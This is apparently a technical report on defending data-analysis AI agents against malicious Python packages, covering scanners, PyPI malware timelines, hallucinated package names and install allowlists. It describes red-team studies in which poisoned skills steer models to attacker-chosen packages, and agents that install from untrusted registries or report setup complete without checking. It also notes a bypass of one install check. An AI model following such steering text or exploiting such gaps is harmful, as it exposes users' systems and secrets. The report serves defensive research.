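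The name of a module or function isn't always enough to tell whether a file is dangerous. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged harmless image-recognition models for using `getattr`, a function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can also use `getattr`. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, therefore traces what a file would do with each suspicious function and uses a language model to judge the result. It missed no malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but it took about four seconds per file, while the others took a fraction of a second. With a different, smaller language model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

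A pickle file uses a small, fixed set of instructions, whereas a Python script can use the whole language. Blocking functions by name is therefore likely to be harder for scripts, and these figures may overstate how well it would work.

### Mistakes and deliberate attacks

The best evidence for hard-coded restrictions comes from an older test of agents, *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *RedCode* gave agents 4,050 risky requests covering 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file or sending a sensitive file to a server. Some requests contained Python or Bash code to run, and others described the task in words. The agents worked inside containers. After each request, a script checked what had happened, for example by looking for the file the agent was told to delete, and recorded whether the agent had refused, tried and failed, or done the harm.

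Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and agent software. The combinations with OpenCodeInterpreter refused more of the Python requests, and did less harm, than those with the other two agent programs, CodeAct and ReAct. OpenCodeInterpreter had built-in restrictions on certain commands, including `os.remove()`, which deletes a file. When a restriction blocked a command, the resulting permission error could count as a refusal even if the model had been willing to run it.

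OpenCodeInterpreter also ran its own specially trained models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the restrictions. Guo and colleagues credit the restrictions in one passage but call them only a potential explanation in another. They found that models specially trained for CodeAct refused the least, so special training does not by itself make an agent more cautious. That makes the restrictions a plausible explanation, but a proper test would run the same model with and without them.

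The restrictions protected the disk but often failed to stop other kinds of harm. In an additional test, Guo and colleagues asked one OpenCodeInterpreter agent to run code that never released the memory it used. The agent refused 5.8% of the requests and carried out 71.7%. Creating many objects and keeping them is ordinary Python, so no blocklist entry would match it. When the researchers asked the same agent to fetch harmful web pages, it refused 23% of requests if the address contained a word such as "dangerous", but only 0.8% if the address was made of random characters.

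Adding safety instructions to the prompt modestly reduced the share of harmful requests that an agent using GPT-3.5 and ReAct carried out, from 79% to 62% when the request contained Python code and from 88% to 83% when it described the steps in words. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones may respond differently.

RedCode's requests were harmful, but Guo and colleagues did not design them to get past OpenCodeInterpreter's restrictions. Like a model's own mistakes, they tend to use the obvious command. The PALChain and PandasAI researchers, by contrast, studied a particular filter and looked for a gap. A blocklist can do well against requests like RedCode's and still fail against someone looking for a way around it.

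A blocklist entry for `os.remove()` is easy to add and could save the shop owner's sales file from a careless clean-up line. Giving the sandbox a copy of the file and keeping the original outside would protect the data from that line, from deletion through `pathlib`, from pandas overwriting the file, and from anyone who finds another way to delete it.

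## Can malicious packages be blocked as they are discovered?

Delay is the main weakness of a package blocklist, unlike a module blocklist. A package blocklist protects an agent better when people find malicious packages sooner and miss fewer of them.

### From a report to a block

PyPI learns about most malware from outsiders. Security researchers scan new uploads and report what they find, and since 2024 any user has been able to report malware from a project's page. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted reporters, which can trigger an automatic quarantine that stops people from installing the package.

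The findings also go into a public list kept by OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. The list collects reports of malicious packages from many registries, including packages with misleading names and those published through stolen accounts. It uses the format of OSV, a public database of software flaws, where each malware record has an identifier beginning with "MAL-". *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) counted 15,929 PyPI entries in OSV by April 2025, of which 8,966 were malware.

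*Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) shows how a program can send OSV a package's name and version and receive any matching malware record. An operator could run this query before each `pip install` and refuse the package if a record comes back. The query should include the version, because a query for litellm by name alone would return the record for the malicious releases, and the operator would block the good releases too.

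The list also contains mistakes. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes importing OpenSSF's records and publishing them without human review, because a delay of several days would help attackers. Some reports later turn out to be wrong, and OpenSSF keeps a folder of withdrawn ones. GitHub therefore halts any import that contains more records than a preset limit, and it can undo a whole batch. An operator who copies OSV records straight into a blocklist needs similar precautions, since one false report about pandas would stop most data analysis.

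### How long malware stays available

According to PyPI (2025), the registry processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. But these times start when a report arrives, so they leave out the time a package was online before anyone reported it.

For two packages hijacked in 2026, PyPI published the time to the first report and the time from that report to quarantine. The malicious litellm releases were online for 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes before quarantine. People install litellm 15 to 20 million times a week, and 13 people reported the malicious releases. For telnyx, the first report took 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantine took another 1 hour 57 minutes, even though the quarantine was automatic.

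An obscure package has fewer users who might notice malware in it. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Discovery has probably become faster since that package appeared. PyPI (2024) reported that the time malware spent online had fallen from months and days to hours and minutes, though its figures left out nights and weekends. All such figures cover only the malware that somebody eventually found.

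Operators can compensate for some of the delay with a cooldown, a rule that makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, such as three days. PyPI recommends this, and the installers pip and uv support it. Douglas says OSV classifies most malicious packages within three days, but gives no data. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious litellm and telnyx releases. But it delays urgent security fixes unless the operator makes exceptions for them, and it doesn't stop malware that stays hidden for years.

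### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

Scanners could shorten the delay if operators or registries could trust their verdicts. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the *RedCode* team) tested 11 scanners on npm, the JavaScript registry, using 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. The table shows five of the results, with error rates calculated from the published scores.

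| Scanner | What it looks for | Malicious packages missed | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Any use of sensitive functions | 1.3% | 85.5% |
| GuardDog | Suspicious install scripts and links, and sensitive data flowing to the network | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| IntelGuard | A language model's comparison with known malware | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt by the researchers | A language model's judgement of the code alone | 55.6% | 0.7% |
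| GENIE | Strictly defined flows of data | 53.9% | 0.1% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between what code can do and what its author intends. A build script and an attacker's back door can both call the function that starts another program. Packj flags that function wherever it appears, so it flags nearly all the malware but also most of the harmless packages. GENIE requires much stronger evidence, such as three or more kinds of system information sent to the same web address, so it misses attacks that send less.

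Even small error rates become a burden at the scale of a registry. With about 750 new projects a day, flagging 1.5% of harmless ones would produce around 11 false alarms daily, and flagging 2.5% nearly 19. The real numbers might be lower, because popular packages tend to trigger more false alarms than ordinary ones. The measured rates of missed malware may be too low, since the test could include only malware that people had already identified.

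Trials on live PyPI uploads produced few false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner tuned to flag only 0.1% of harmless packages. Over 37 days it examined 91,949 packages and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 uploads, of which 113 were malicious. Most of its false alarms were users' test packages that called suspicious functions harmlessly. Neither trial could measure how much malware the scanner missed, because nobody knew how much the uploads contained.

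### Names that nobody has registered yet

None of these methods covers Package X, the forecasting library that the model made up. Until someone registers that name, a scanner has no code to examine and OSV has nothing to record. If an attacker registers it on Monday night, an agent that requests the package on Tuesday morning will install the attacker's code. The blocklist can include the package only after someone reports it.

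*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) points out that checking whether a package exists doesn't help either. Until someone registers the name, pip could not install the package anyway, and once an attacker registers it, the package passes the check.

At a security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how often models invent packages. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

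Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The November version replaces the figures in earlier versions, which had counted some correct module names as invented packages. For this version, Churilov looked up the names on the live registries, using two methods for each. A name counted as invented if no package had that name when the model wrote it.

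| Model | Python packages invented | JavaScript packages invented | Both languages | Responses with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The first three percentage columns are shares of package mentions. GPT-5.4-mini looks better in the last column partly because it declined, or gave no usable code, for 31.5% of the prompts. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. DeepSeek, the only open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap that Spracklen and colleagues found was absent in this small group.

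All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 of them for PyPI. An attacker who registered one of the 104 could reach users of every model in the study. Fifty-four of the names differ from a real package's name by one character.

### Do attackers register the names?

Churilov could study this because the list of shared names was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026. If attackers had been using the list, the published names should have been registered more often than the unpublished ones. Over those six months, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group.

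Publication therefore had no visible effect, but the main comparison was too small to detect a rise from 1% to anything below about 10%. Registration also does not necessarily mean an attack, because researchers and defenders reserve names too. Churilov could link only one of the 25 registrations to malware, an npm package. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. The count may also leave out some attacks on PyPI, because Churilov could not date packages that PyPI had already removed as malware and classed their names as unknown.

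The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. npm has put placeholders under its 13 names. The 10 PyPI packages are gone, but models still recommend them.

The study has several limits. The prompts cover general programming, not data analysis in particular. They have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. The models answered each prompt once and could not search a registry or run their code.

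An agent that can look up package names might avoid many of these errors, but none of these studies tested this. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial agents with tool access still fetched code repositories and add-on skills under invented names.

An agent's retry loop could also increase the risk. Churilov excluded names that were the correct import names of real packages and appeared only in import statements. That makes sense for code that a person reads, but an agent may pass such a name to pip, as in the `sklearn` mix-up.

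### An estimate for 10,000 install requests

Suppose an operator's agents make 10,000 requests to install Python packages, with no allowlist in place. If the models invented 5% of the names, 500 requests are for packages that did not exist when the model learned its habits. If people have since registered 1.1% of those names, as they had 25 of Churilov's 2,282, then

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.011 = 5.5

so the agents install a stranger's package five or six times. The other 494 or so requests fail, as the one for Package X did. Counting only PyPI, where people registered 22 of 1,746 invented names, and using the highest and lowest Python rates in the table, the result is between 5.5 and 7.5.

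The calculation assumes that agents request invented packages as often as the models in the study mentioned them, and that they request the registered names as often as the unregistered ones. It also assumes that the agents don't look names up or notice bad packages themselves. The 1.1% is the share after about six months. It would be smaller soon after a model's release and would grow as people registered more names.

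A stranger's package may be harmless. If one in 25 were malicious, the share that Churilov linked to malware, the agents would install a malicious package about once in 45,000 requests. That figure is based on a single npm case and 22 packages that nobody inspected, so it could easily be too low or too high.

The 5% figure is probably too high for routine analysis. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026), six models wrote 1,134 scripts for realistic tasks with mainstream libraries, including numerical work, machine learning and charts, and none imported an invented package. The same models also wrote 600 scripts for prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 of those imported a package that didn't exist.

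Both sets of prompts steered the models towards particular libraries, so neither shows how an agent would choose on its own. The results still suggest that the risk is concentrated in unusual requests. A model would rarely invent a library name when asked for a weekly sales total in pandas, but would be more likely to when asked for a holiday-adjusted forecast. If the rate for an operator's work were 0.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would drop to about one stranger's package in 18,000 requests.

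### What the blocklist catches, and what an allowlist does instead

Operators could try to blocklist invented names before anyone registers them. Churilov estimates that a search like the one in the study costs about $1,160, which a defender can afford as easily as an attacker. PyPI already prohibits some names. When Churilov sent it an earlier version of the shared list, its rules left only 41 of the names open to registration.

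A list like this would work best for names that many models invent. But in the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model. The operator would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model, and would still miss names that only unusual prompts produce.

OSV's records are more useful for names with a known history. If someone managed to register one of the ten former malware names on PyPI again, a block on every version would stop an agent from installing the new package, as long as the operator had kept the entry after the original package was gone. OSV's records for misspellings of popular names often cover every version, so they can block packages that reuse those names.

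A blocklist also helps when copies of a malicious package remain available after the registry removes it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports finding more than 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors, which are servers that copy PyPI's contents. Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 malicious versions from mirrors after npm had removed them. An agent that installs from a mirror could get one of these copies years after the public warning, unless the operator also checks OSV.

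An install allowlist would block all of these packages without needing any information about them. It would block Package X both before and after an attacker registered it, and a former malware name whether or not OSV had a record of it. The estimated five or six installs would fall to zero if nobody had approved the names. The allowlist would also block the harmless holiday calendar until somebody reviewed it. It would not stop a hijacked release of a package approved by name.

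The review has to check more than whether a package exists and has no OSV record. Hillah and colleagues found two packages that would pass both checks although they had been on PyPI for less than six months and listed no author. There is no evidence that either is malicious, and many legitimate new projects look the same. Their detector gave each package a 30% chance of being a problem, which is high enough for human review but too low for automatic blocking.

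## Will the agent itself notice a bad package?

An operator could also skip both lists and rely on the model to refuse bad packages. This idea has some merit because models can name popular libraries and describe many past attacks. In tests from 2026, coding agents nearly always spotted misspelt names, but usually installed packages from untrusted sources and never refused a version with a known flaw.

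### What agents caught while setting up a project

Bagmar and Saraf gave agents small Python projects that looked ordinary but had something wrong in their files. The prompt asked the agent to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the project worked. It didn't mention security. They wrote twelve scenarios and ran them in June 2026 on nine combinations of a model and an agent program, the software that carries out the model's commands. The combinations covered seven models and four programs: Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor.

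The researchers counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything harmful. A later warning did not count, because a malicious package could already have run its code. They scored the runs mainly on the commands the agent ran and the packages it installed, rather than on what it said it had done.

The table adds up the published scores of all nine combinations for the main scenarios.

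| Problem in the project | Runs in which the agent caught it | Combinations that caught it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 7 of 9 |
| Plausible variant of a name, usually with a hyphen or dot missing | 217 of 270 | 3 of 9 |
| Error message that recommends an unrelated package | 90 of 90 | 9 of 9 |
| Extra registry that offers a fake, higher version of a popular package | 55 of 90 | 5 of 9 |
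| Untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry named only inside the requirements file | 25 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 | 0 of 9 |

Plausible variants were harder to notice than misspellings, and Cursor installed them in 28 of 30 runs. Across all tests with a single wrong name, agents tried to install the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those runs, the agent corrected or reported the mistake afterwards, which would have been too late if an attacker had owned the name.

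Agents did much worse when the package name was right but the registry was wrong. Pip has an option that adds another registry to search, and many companies use it for internal packages. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that models treat the option as routine because they have seen it in many harmless projects, whereas misspelt names often appear in security warnings.

Even the 55 catches in the fourth row may overstate how often the agents notice a bad package. In that scenario, the project needed one package from an internal registry, which also offered a fake version 99 of pytest, a popular testing tool. pip compares the versions from all its registries and installs the highest. Some models avoided the fake because they installed the packages in separate commands to prevent version conflicts, not because they suspected an attack.

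For the last row, the researchers used ten popular packages, each fixed at an old version with a published flaw. Every combination installed the old version every time. Claude Opus 4.8 named the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot, and the other models never mentioned it. An old flaw is less urgent than malware because it does no harm until someone exploits it. The models could describe these flaws when asked.

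The perfect score for error messages is relevant to a data-analysis agent, because its retry loop installs packages in response to errors. However, the coding agents could check the message against the project. They noticed that the recommended package was not in any of the project's dependency lists, and that the project already contained the module it needed. The shop owner's agent would lack those clues, because it has only a sales file and a script that the model wrote itself.

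Bagmar and Saraf did not test people on the same scenarios, and people may miss many of the same problems. Their results also apply only to the models as they were when tested, since companies update their models without changing the names.

### Why the same model did well in one program and badly in another

Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in 9 of 30 runs on an identical project in Copilot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern when the registry was on the internet, catching it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot.

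The run records show that when Opus refused, it had downloaded the package without installing it, opened the file that would run on import, and found code that searched for keys and other secrets and sent them to a server. In a run that failed, Sonnet never opened the package and reported that the setup was complete. But when the researchers asked Sonnet for a quick security review after the installation, it found the problem in all 10 runs.

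Bagmar and Saraf think the outcome depends on whether the program prompts the model to check a package before installing it. Claude Code has an approval step before each command, which they say gives the model a chance to act on warning signs, while Copilot ran commands immediately. Copilot's built-in instructions put more weight on security, and they seem to have made its models treat an unfamiliar internet address as suspicious. The instructions did little when the address was local, because it looked like a developer's own test server.

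The comparison is good evidence that the program matters, because the model and the project stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the approval step and the instructions explain the difference, because the two programs also differ in other ways. An operator can infer little from a model's good score in Claude Code about how it will behave in a data-analysis product, which is a different program with different instructions.

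### Do agents check where software came from?

An agent doesn't have to find malicious code to become suspicious. Many publishers provide provenance signals, which are pieces of evidence about where software came from and what it contains. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested four kinds:

- A signed release carries a cryptographic signature, which anyone with the publisher's key can use to confirm that the publisher produced the file.
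- A build attestation is a signed record of the source code and the build system that produced the file.
- A software bill of materials lists the components inside the software.
- A channel declaration states which websites and accounts speak for the project.

None of these proves that software is safe, but a signature from the wrong person would be a good reason to stop.

Shan took six real research projects in supercomputing and quantum computing and made nine copies of each. Some copies had one valid signal, one had all four, and two had a signature or attestation from someone other than the declared publisher, as a forged release might. One had no added signal, and another had contradictory project records. The agent was asked to install the copy. Shan fixed the plan in a dated deposit before running the 1,920 main trials, and added a smaller supplement on three frontier models.

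| Model | Trials | Trials in which it opened a signal before any installation | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | Free, on a local computer |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | $0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | 72 | 0 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | $1.00 |

In the main trials, agents opened a signal before installing in 9 of 1,920 cases (0.5%). Verification would have exposed the forged signatures, but no agent in either part of the study ran a command to verify a signal, so the forgeries made no difference.

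The 0.5% rate depends partly on the choice of models. Qwen accounts for well over half the trials and usually finished in two steps, so it barely explored the projects. Sonnet's rate was higher, but still only 2.5%. Fable cost about ten times as much per trial as Sonnet and opened nothing. However, it had only 50 trials because the study reached its spending limit, and roughly half of those used copies with no added signal. Its true rate could be as high as 7%.

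The test conditions may also have discouraged checking. The containers had no network access, so an agent could not download a missing verification tool or consult a public record of signatures. Most installation commands also failed, because pip could not fetch the projects' dependencies. Shan counted each decision to install, whether or not the command worked.

Shan used two agent programs that differed only in whether the agent had to ask for approval before each command, which a script always granted. Agents opened a signal first in 3 of 960 trials with the approval step and 6 of 960 without it. This casts some doubt on the idea that pausing for approval makes models more careful, but the behaviour was so rare that the test could have missed a real effect. The study also did not test what happens when a human reads the request and refuses.

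### When a trusted text recommends the package

Many agents load skills, which are files of standing instructions on things like coding style and preferred libraries. Users often get them from public marketplaces or other people's projects. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) edited a skill so that models would favour a package chosen by the attacker, an attack they call dependency steering. They then gave five open models ordinary programming tasks and counted how often the answers imported or recommended that package.

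When the skill simply recommended the package, models used it in 2% to 88% of answers, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The researchers then had another model repeatedly rewrite the added text and keep the approaches that worked, which raised the range to between 21% and 100%. A package whose name was based on numpy, a library most data-analysis agents use, appeared in 42% to 100% of answers.

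The attack also weakened the agents' best defence, which was apparently to correct misspelt names. When the chosen name was a misspelling of requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, the plain recommendation worked at most 14% of the time. With the rewritten skill, the misspelt name appeared in 61% to 100% of answers.

These rates come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models in the other tests. Liu and colleagues measured the code the models wrote, not whether an agent installed the package. Their search maximised success without regard to how suspicious the text looked, so a person who read one of these skills might have noticed the attack.

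A trusted text can mislead an agent even when nobody has tampered with it. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt that describes the site for AI agents and often covers software documentation. According to Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026), Ars Technica reported in August 2026 that such files were leading agents to install code that the websites' owners did not control.

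*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures from researchers at an Israeli startup, who scanned 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, about 2%, a file pointed to a package or internet domain that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes, including renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and documentation that a model had made up.

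The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. Within an hour, the server received a request from a computer at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

This differs from slopsquatting because the agent doesn't have to invent the name, and from prompt injection because the company that wrote the instruction meant no harm. The danger arises when somebody else registers the name. The published figures show that this happens on real company networks, not only in tests. They can't show how often agents install such packages, because they exclude agents that read the same files and refused to install anything.

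### Asking the agent to be careful

Models often have the knowledge they need, so an operator might tell them to use it. Bagmar and Saraf added increasingly detailed security instructions to the prompts of three OpenAI models in Codex, with 15 runs at each level of detail. They tested the instructions on two problems that the models had missed: the registry hidden in a requirements file and a version with a known flaw.

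| Added instruction | Caught the hidden registry | Caught the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any registry other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

The instructions helped a great deal with registries but didn't help with versions, which they didn't mention. In a separate test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version against known flaws, and it refused the flawed version in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without the instruction. The effect on hidden registries may be somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because the same three OpenAI models caught that problem in 9 of 30 runs in the main test with no added instruction.

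A prompt that covered names, registries and versions would probably catch more than any of these, but whoever writes it would have to think of each danger in advance, as with a blocklist. The model might also fail to follow the prompt on some runs.

### A fixed check before installation

Bagmar and Saraf propose taking the decision away from the model. They wrote a program of about 400 lines that intercepts each `pip install` command in Claude Code before it runs. The program blocks the command if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

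1. Does the command give pip a different configuration file, which could switch it to another registry?
2. Does it name a registry other than PyPI or PyPI's test site?
3. Does a requirements file in the command name another registry?
4. Is a package's name one small change away from the name of a popular package?
5. Is the name missing from PyPI?
6. Did the package first appear on PyPI less than 30 days ago?
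7. Does OSV list a flaw in the requested version that another version fixes?

The program then sends its reasons to the agent, which can correct the command or tell the user.

The check caught the problem in 10 of the 11 scenarios it was meant to cover, including the flawed versions that every agent had installed. It missed the error message that recommended an unrelated package, because that package was on PyPI and had nothing unusual about it. Every agent had caught this problem, so the check and the model together caught all 11.

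The name and registry checks wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI, including tomli, which is one letter away from toml. That figure excludes false alarms from the 30-day rule, which would also block harmless new packages.

The researchers tested the check on the same attacks they built it for, so it would probably do worse than 10 out of 11 against new ones. The check also examines only the `pip install` command and any requirements files it names. It can miss packages that an agent installs with a different tool, and it does not identify the transitive dependencies pip will add. In the published outline, the registry test looks for a trusted host's name anywhere in the address, so an attacker could pass it by including that name in a longer address. A domain allowlist that let the sandbox reach only PyPI would be a stronger defence against outside registries.

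The check runs before installation and blocks packages that have a suspicious feature. It permits the rest, so it works like a blocklist made of rules instead of names. It would block Package X while the name was unregistered and for 30 days after an attacker registered it. After that, Package X would pass unless its name resembled a popular one or the agent asked for a version with a listed flaw. An install allowlist would keep blocking it until somebody approved it.

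A hijacked release can get past both the check and an allowlist. If an agent had requested litellm without specifying a version during the 2026 attack, the check would have passed it as an old, popular package on the right registry. An allowlist that approved litellm by name would also have let it through.

The check does avoid some delays in ordinary work. The shop owner's holiday calendar package would pass without a review if it had been on PyPI for more than a month and had a distinctive name. An operator with an allowlist could still use the check to screen requests for new packages, so that reviewers don't spend time on misspellings and names that don't exist.

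## How is an install allowlist built and enforced?

An operator builds an install allowlist by choosing which packages the agent may install, and enforces it by blocking all others. Enforcement is harder than it sounds, because one `pip install` command can install packages that it doesn't name, from servers that the operator didn't choose.

### Where operators enforce the list

The simplest install allowlist is a fixed image, the saved set of files from which a sandbox starts. The operator installs the approved libraries while building the image, then runs the sandbox without access to any registry, so the allowlist is whatever the image contains. The *User Guide* from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, describes how to install packages without PyPI by downloading them into a folder, then installing from that folder with an option that makes pip ignore every registry.

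Without pip in the image, a script with internet access could still use Python's standard library to download a wheel, unpack it and import the contents. A fixed image therefore needs a closed network to keep other libraries out. Even then, a user could upload a wheel alongside the sales file, and the script could unpack and import it.

Another form is a package mirror, an internal server that supplies packages and sits between the sandbox and the public registry. If the mirror holds only approved packages, the agent can run pip as usual and gets a "no match" error for anything else. However, the agent may be able to point pip at another source. PyPA's *pip install* lists a command option and an environment variable that each change the registry, and pip can also install from a web address or a code repository. The mirror restricts the agent only if the network blocks other package sources.

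The operator can also check install commands before they run, as Bagmar and Saraf did. This kind of check is the easiest to evade by installing another way. Theirs misses uv commands that install whatever a project file lists, because those commands don't include package names. They recommend that a production version examine the full set of packages the installer has selected, not the text of the command. Even that would miss a script that downloads and unpacks a wheel itself.

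When a check refuses a package, it can return a message that gives the reason and names an approved alternative, whereas a mirror may return the same error for an unapproved package as for one that doesn't exist. An operator can use both, with the check to explain refusals and the mirror and closed network to enforce the allowlist.

### The decision as an algorithm

According to PyPA, pip reads the request, works out the dependencies, builds wheels where needed, and installs the packages. The allowlist check has to run after pip has worked out the dependencies, when the full set of packages is known, but before any build code runs. The `--dry-run` option stops pip at this point, without installing anything, and `--report` saves the list of resolved packages to a file.

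Let L be the approved list, where each entry gives a package's name, a version and the hash of one file. Let F(r) be the set of files that pip would install for a request r. The operator permits r only if

F(r) ⊆ L

so a single unapproved file among the dependencies is enough to refuse the whole request. A program outside the agent's control can apply the rule as follows, going straight to step 8 if it refuses:

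1. Read the command and any requirements files it uses. Refuse web addresses, local files, and options that change the registry or turn off a check.
2. Normalise each package name.
3. Look up each name in L, and refuse the request if one is missing.
4. Have pip work out the dependencies without installing them, using only the approved mirror and only wheels. Refuse the request if a package has no wheel.
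5. Look up every package and version in the result, and refuse the request if one is missing.
6. Write those versions and their approved hashes to a new requirements file that the agent can't edit.
7. Install from that file, with pip set to reject any file whose hash differs and to add no other packages.
8. Log the request, the decision and the reason, and return the reason to the agent.

Step 1 has to read a requirements file, which is a text file that lists packages for pip to install. According to PyPA's *Requirements File Format*, it can also contain web addresses, paths to local files, references to other requirements files, and options that affect the whole installation. A program that reads only the package names would miss all of these.

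For step 2, the Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization* gives a rule that converts the name to lower case and replaces each run of dots, hyphens and underscores with one hyphen. `Scikit_Learn` becomes `scikit-learn` and matches the list. The rule doesn't add missing hyphens, so `azurecore` still differs from `azure-core`, and an agent that asks for the wrong one gets a refusal.

The ban on source distributions has to begin in step 4, not step 7. When a request names a source archive or a local folder directly, pip runs the project's own build tool to get the package's name and version. A dry run can therefore execute a package's code even though it installs nothing.

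Step 7 uses the new file because rerunning the agent's original command would make pip work out the dependencies again, perhaps with a different result. *Use “pip install” safely* recommends three options that fit this step: `--require-hashes` to check every file, `--no-deps` to avoid adding dependencies, and `--only-binary :all:` to refuse source distributions.

### The sales forecast under an allowlist

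Suppose the operator has approved pandas and its dependencies, plus statsmodels, scipy and packaging. The image already contains pandas, so the script imports it without a request. If the agent runs `pip install pandas` anyway, pip normally keeps the installed version.

Statsmodels passes the lookup in step 3. In step 4, pip finds that statsmodels also needs patsy, a library for writing statistical formulas, which the operator forgot to allow. The request fails at step 5, and the log records patsy as the reason. Once someone reviews patsy and adds it, the same request succeeds.

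The holiday calendar isn't on the list, so the request fails at step 3. Suppose a reviewer finds it harmless, but its author published only a source distribution. The operator can build a wheel from the source on a separate machine with `pip wheel` and put it on the mirror. The new entry in L contains the hash of that wheel, and the next forecast can include holidays.

Package X also fails at step 3, whether or not anyone has registered it. But it looks the same in the log as the holiday calendar, since both are plausible names that aren't on the list, so someone still has to find out which of them is real.

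### Dependencies that nobody approved

Approving packages one at a time often causes failures like the one with patsy. It is easier to run step 4 while reviewing a package and then approve or reject the whole set.

If an operator permits anything that an approved package requires, the package's maintainers can add to the allowlist, and so can anyone who steals their publishing credentials. A hijacked release of statsmodels could add a malicious package to the list by including it as a dependency.

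### Modules that several packages supply

Several packages provide the image-processing module `cv2`, including opencv-python and opencv-python-headless, a version for servers without a screen. If the operator has approved only the headless version, an agent that sees an error about `cv2` may ask for opencv-python and get a refusal, even though the approved package would have worked. The check can prevent this with a table that maps each module name to its approved package, such as `cv2` to opencv-python-headless and `sklearn` to scikit-learn.

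If the operator approves both packages and the agent installs both, one can overwrite the other's files because they write to the same folder. More generally, approving a package does not reserve its module's name. A wheel for an unrelated package could contain a module called `pandas`, and pip's hash check would accept the wheel because it matches its listed hash. Reviewers can catch this by comparing the modules in each new wheel with those in packages already approved.

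### A second registry in a project file

A project's files can add a registry, and installers differ in how they treat it. pip gives no registry priority over another, which is how agents installed the fake version 99 of pytest. A contributor to *Dependency notation including the index URL*, a thread on a Python forum, says that an operator can hide a package in a private registry, but pip will "unmask" it if any other registry offers the same name. The only remedy the contributor gives is to avoid every registry that the operator doesn't control.

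In December 2022, an attacker used this behaviour by publishing a package on PyPI under the name torchtriton, a dependency that PyTorch's developers kept on their own registry. Bagmar and Saraf report that the package stole private keys and environment variables from people who ran the standard installation command.

The installer uv tries to prevent such attacks by stopping at the first registry that has the package. Yet Astral's *Package indexes*, the documentation from uv's developer, describes two rules that can undo an allowlist:

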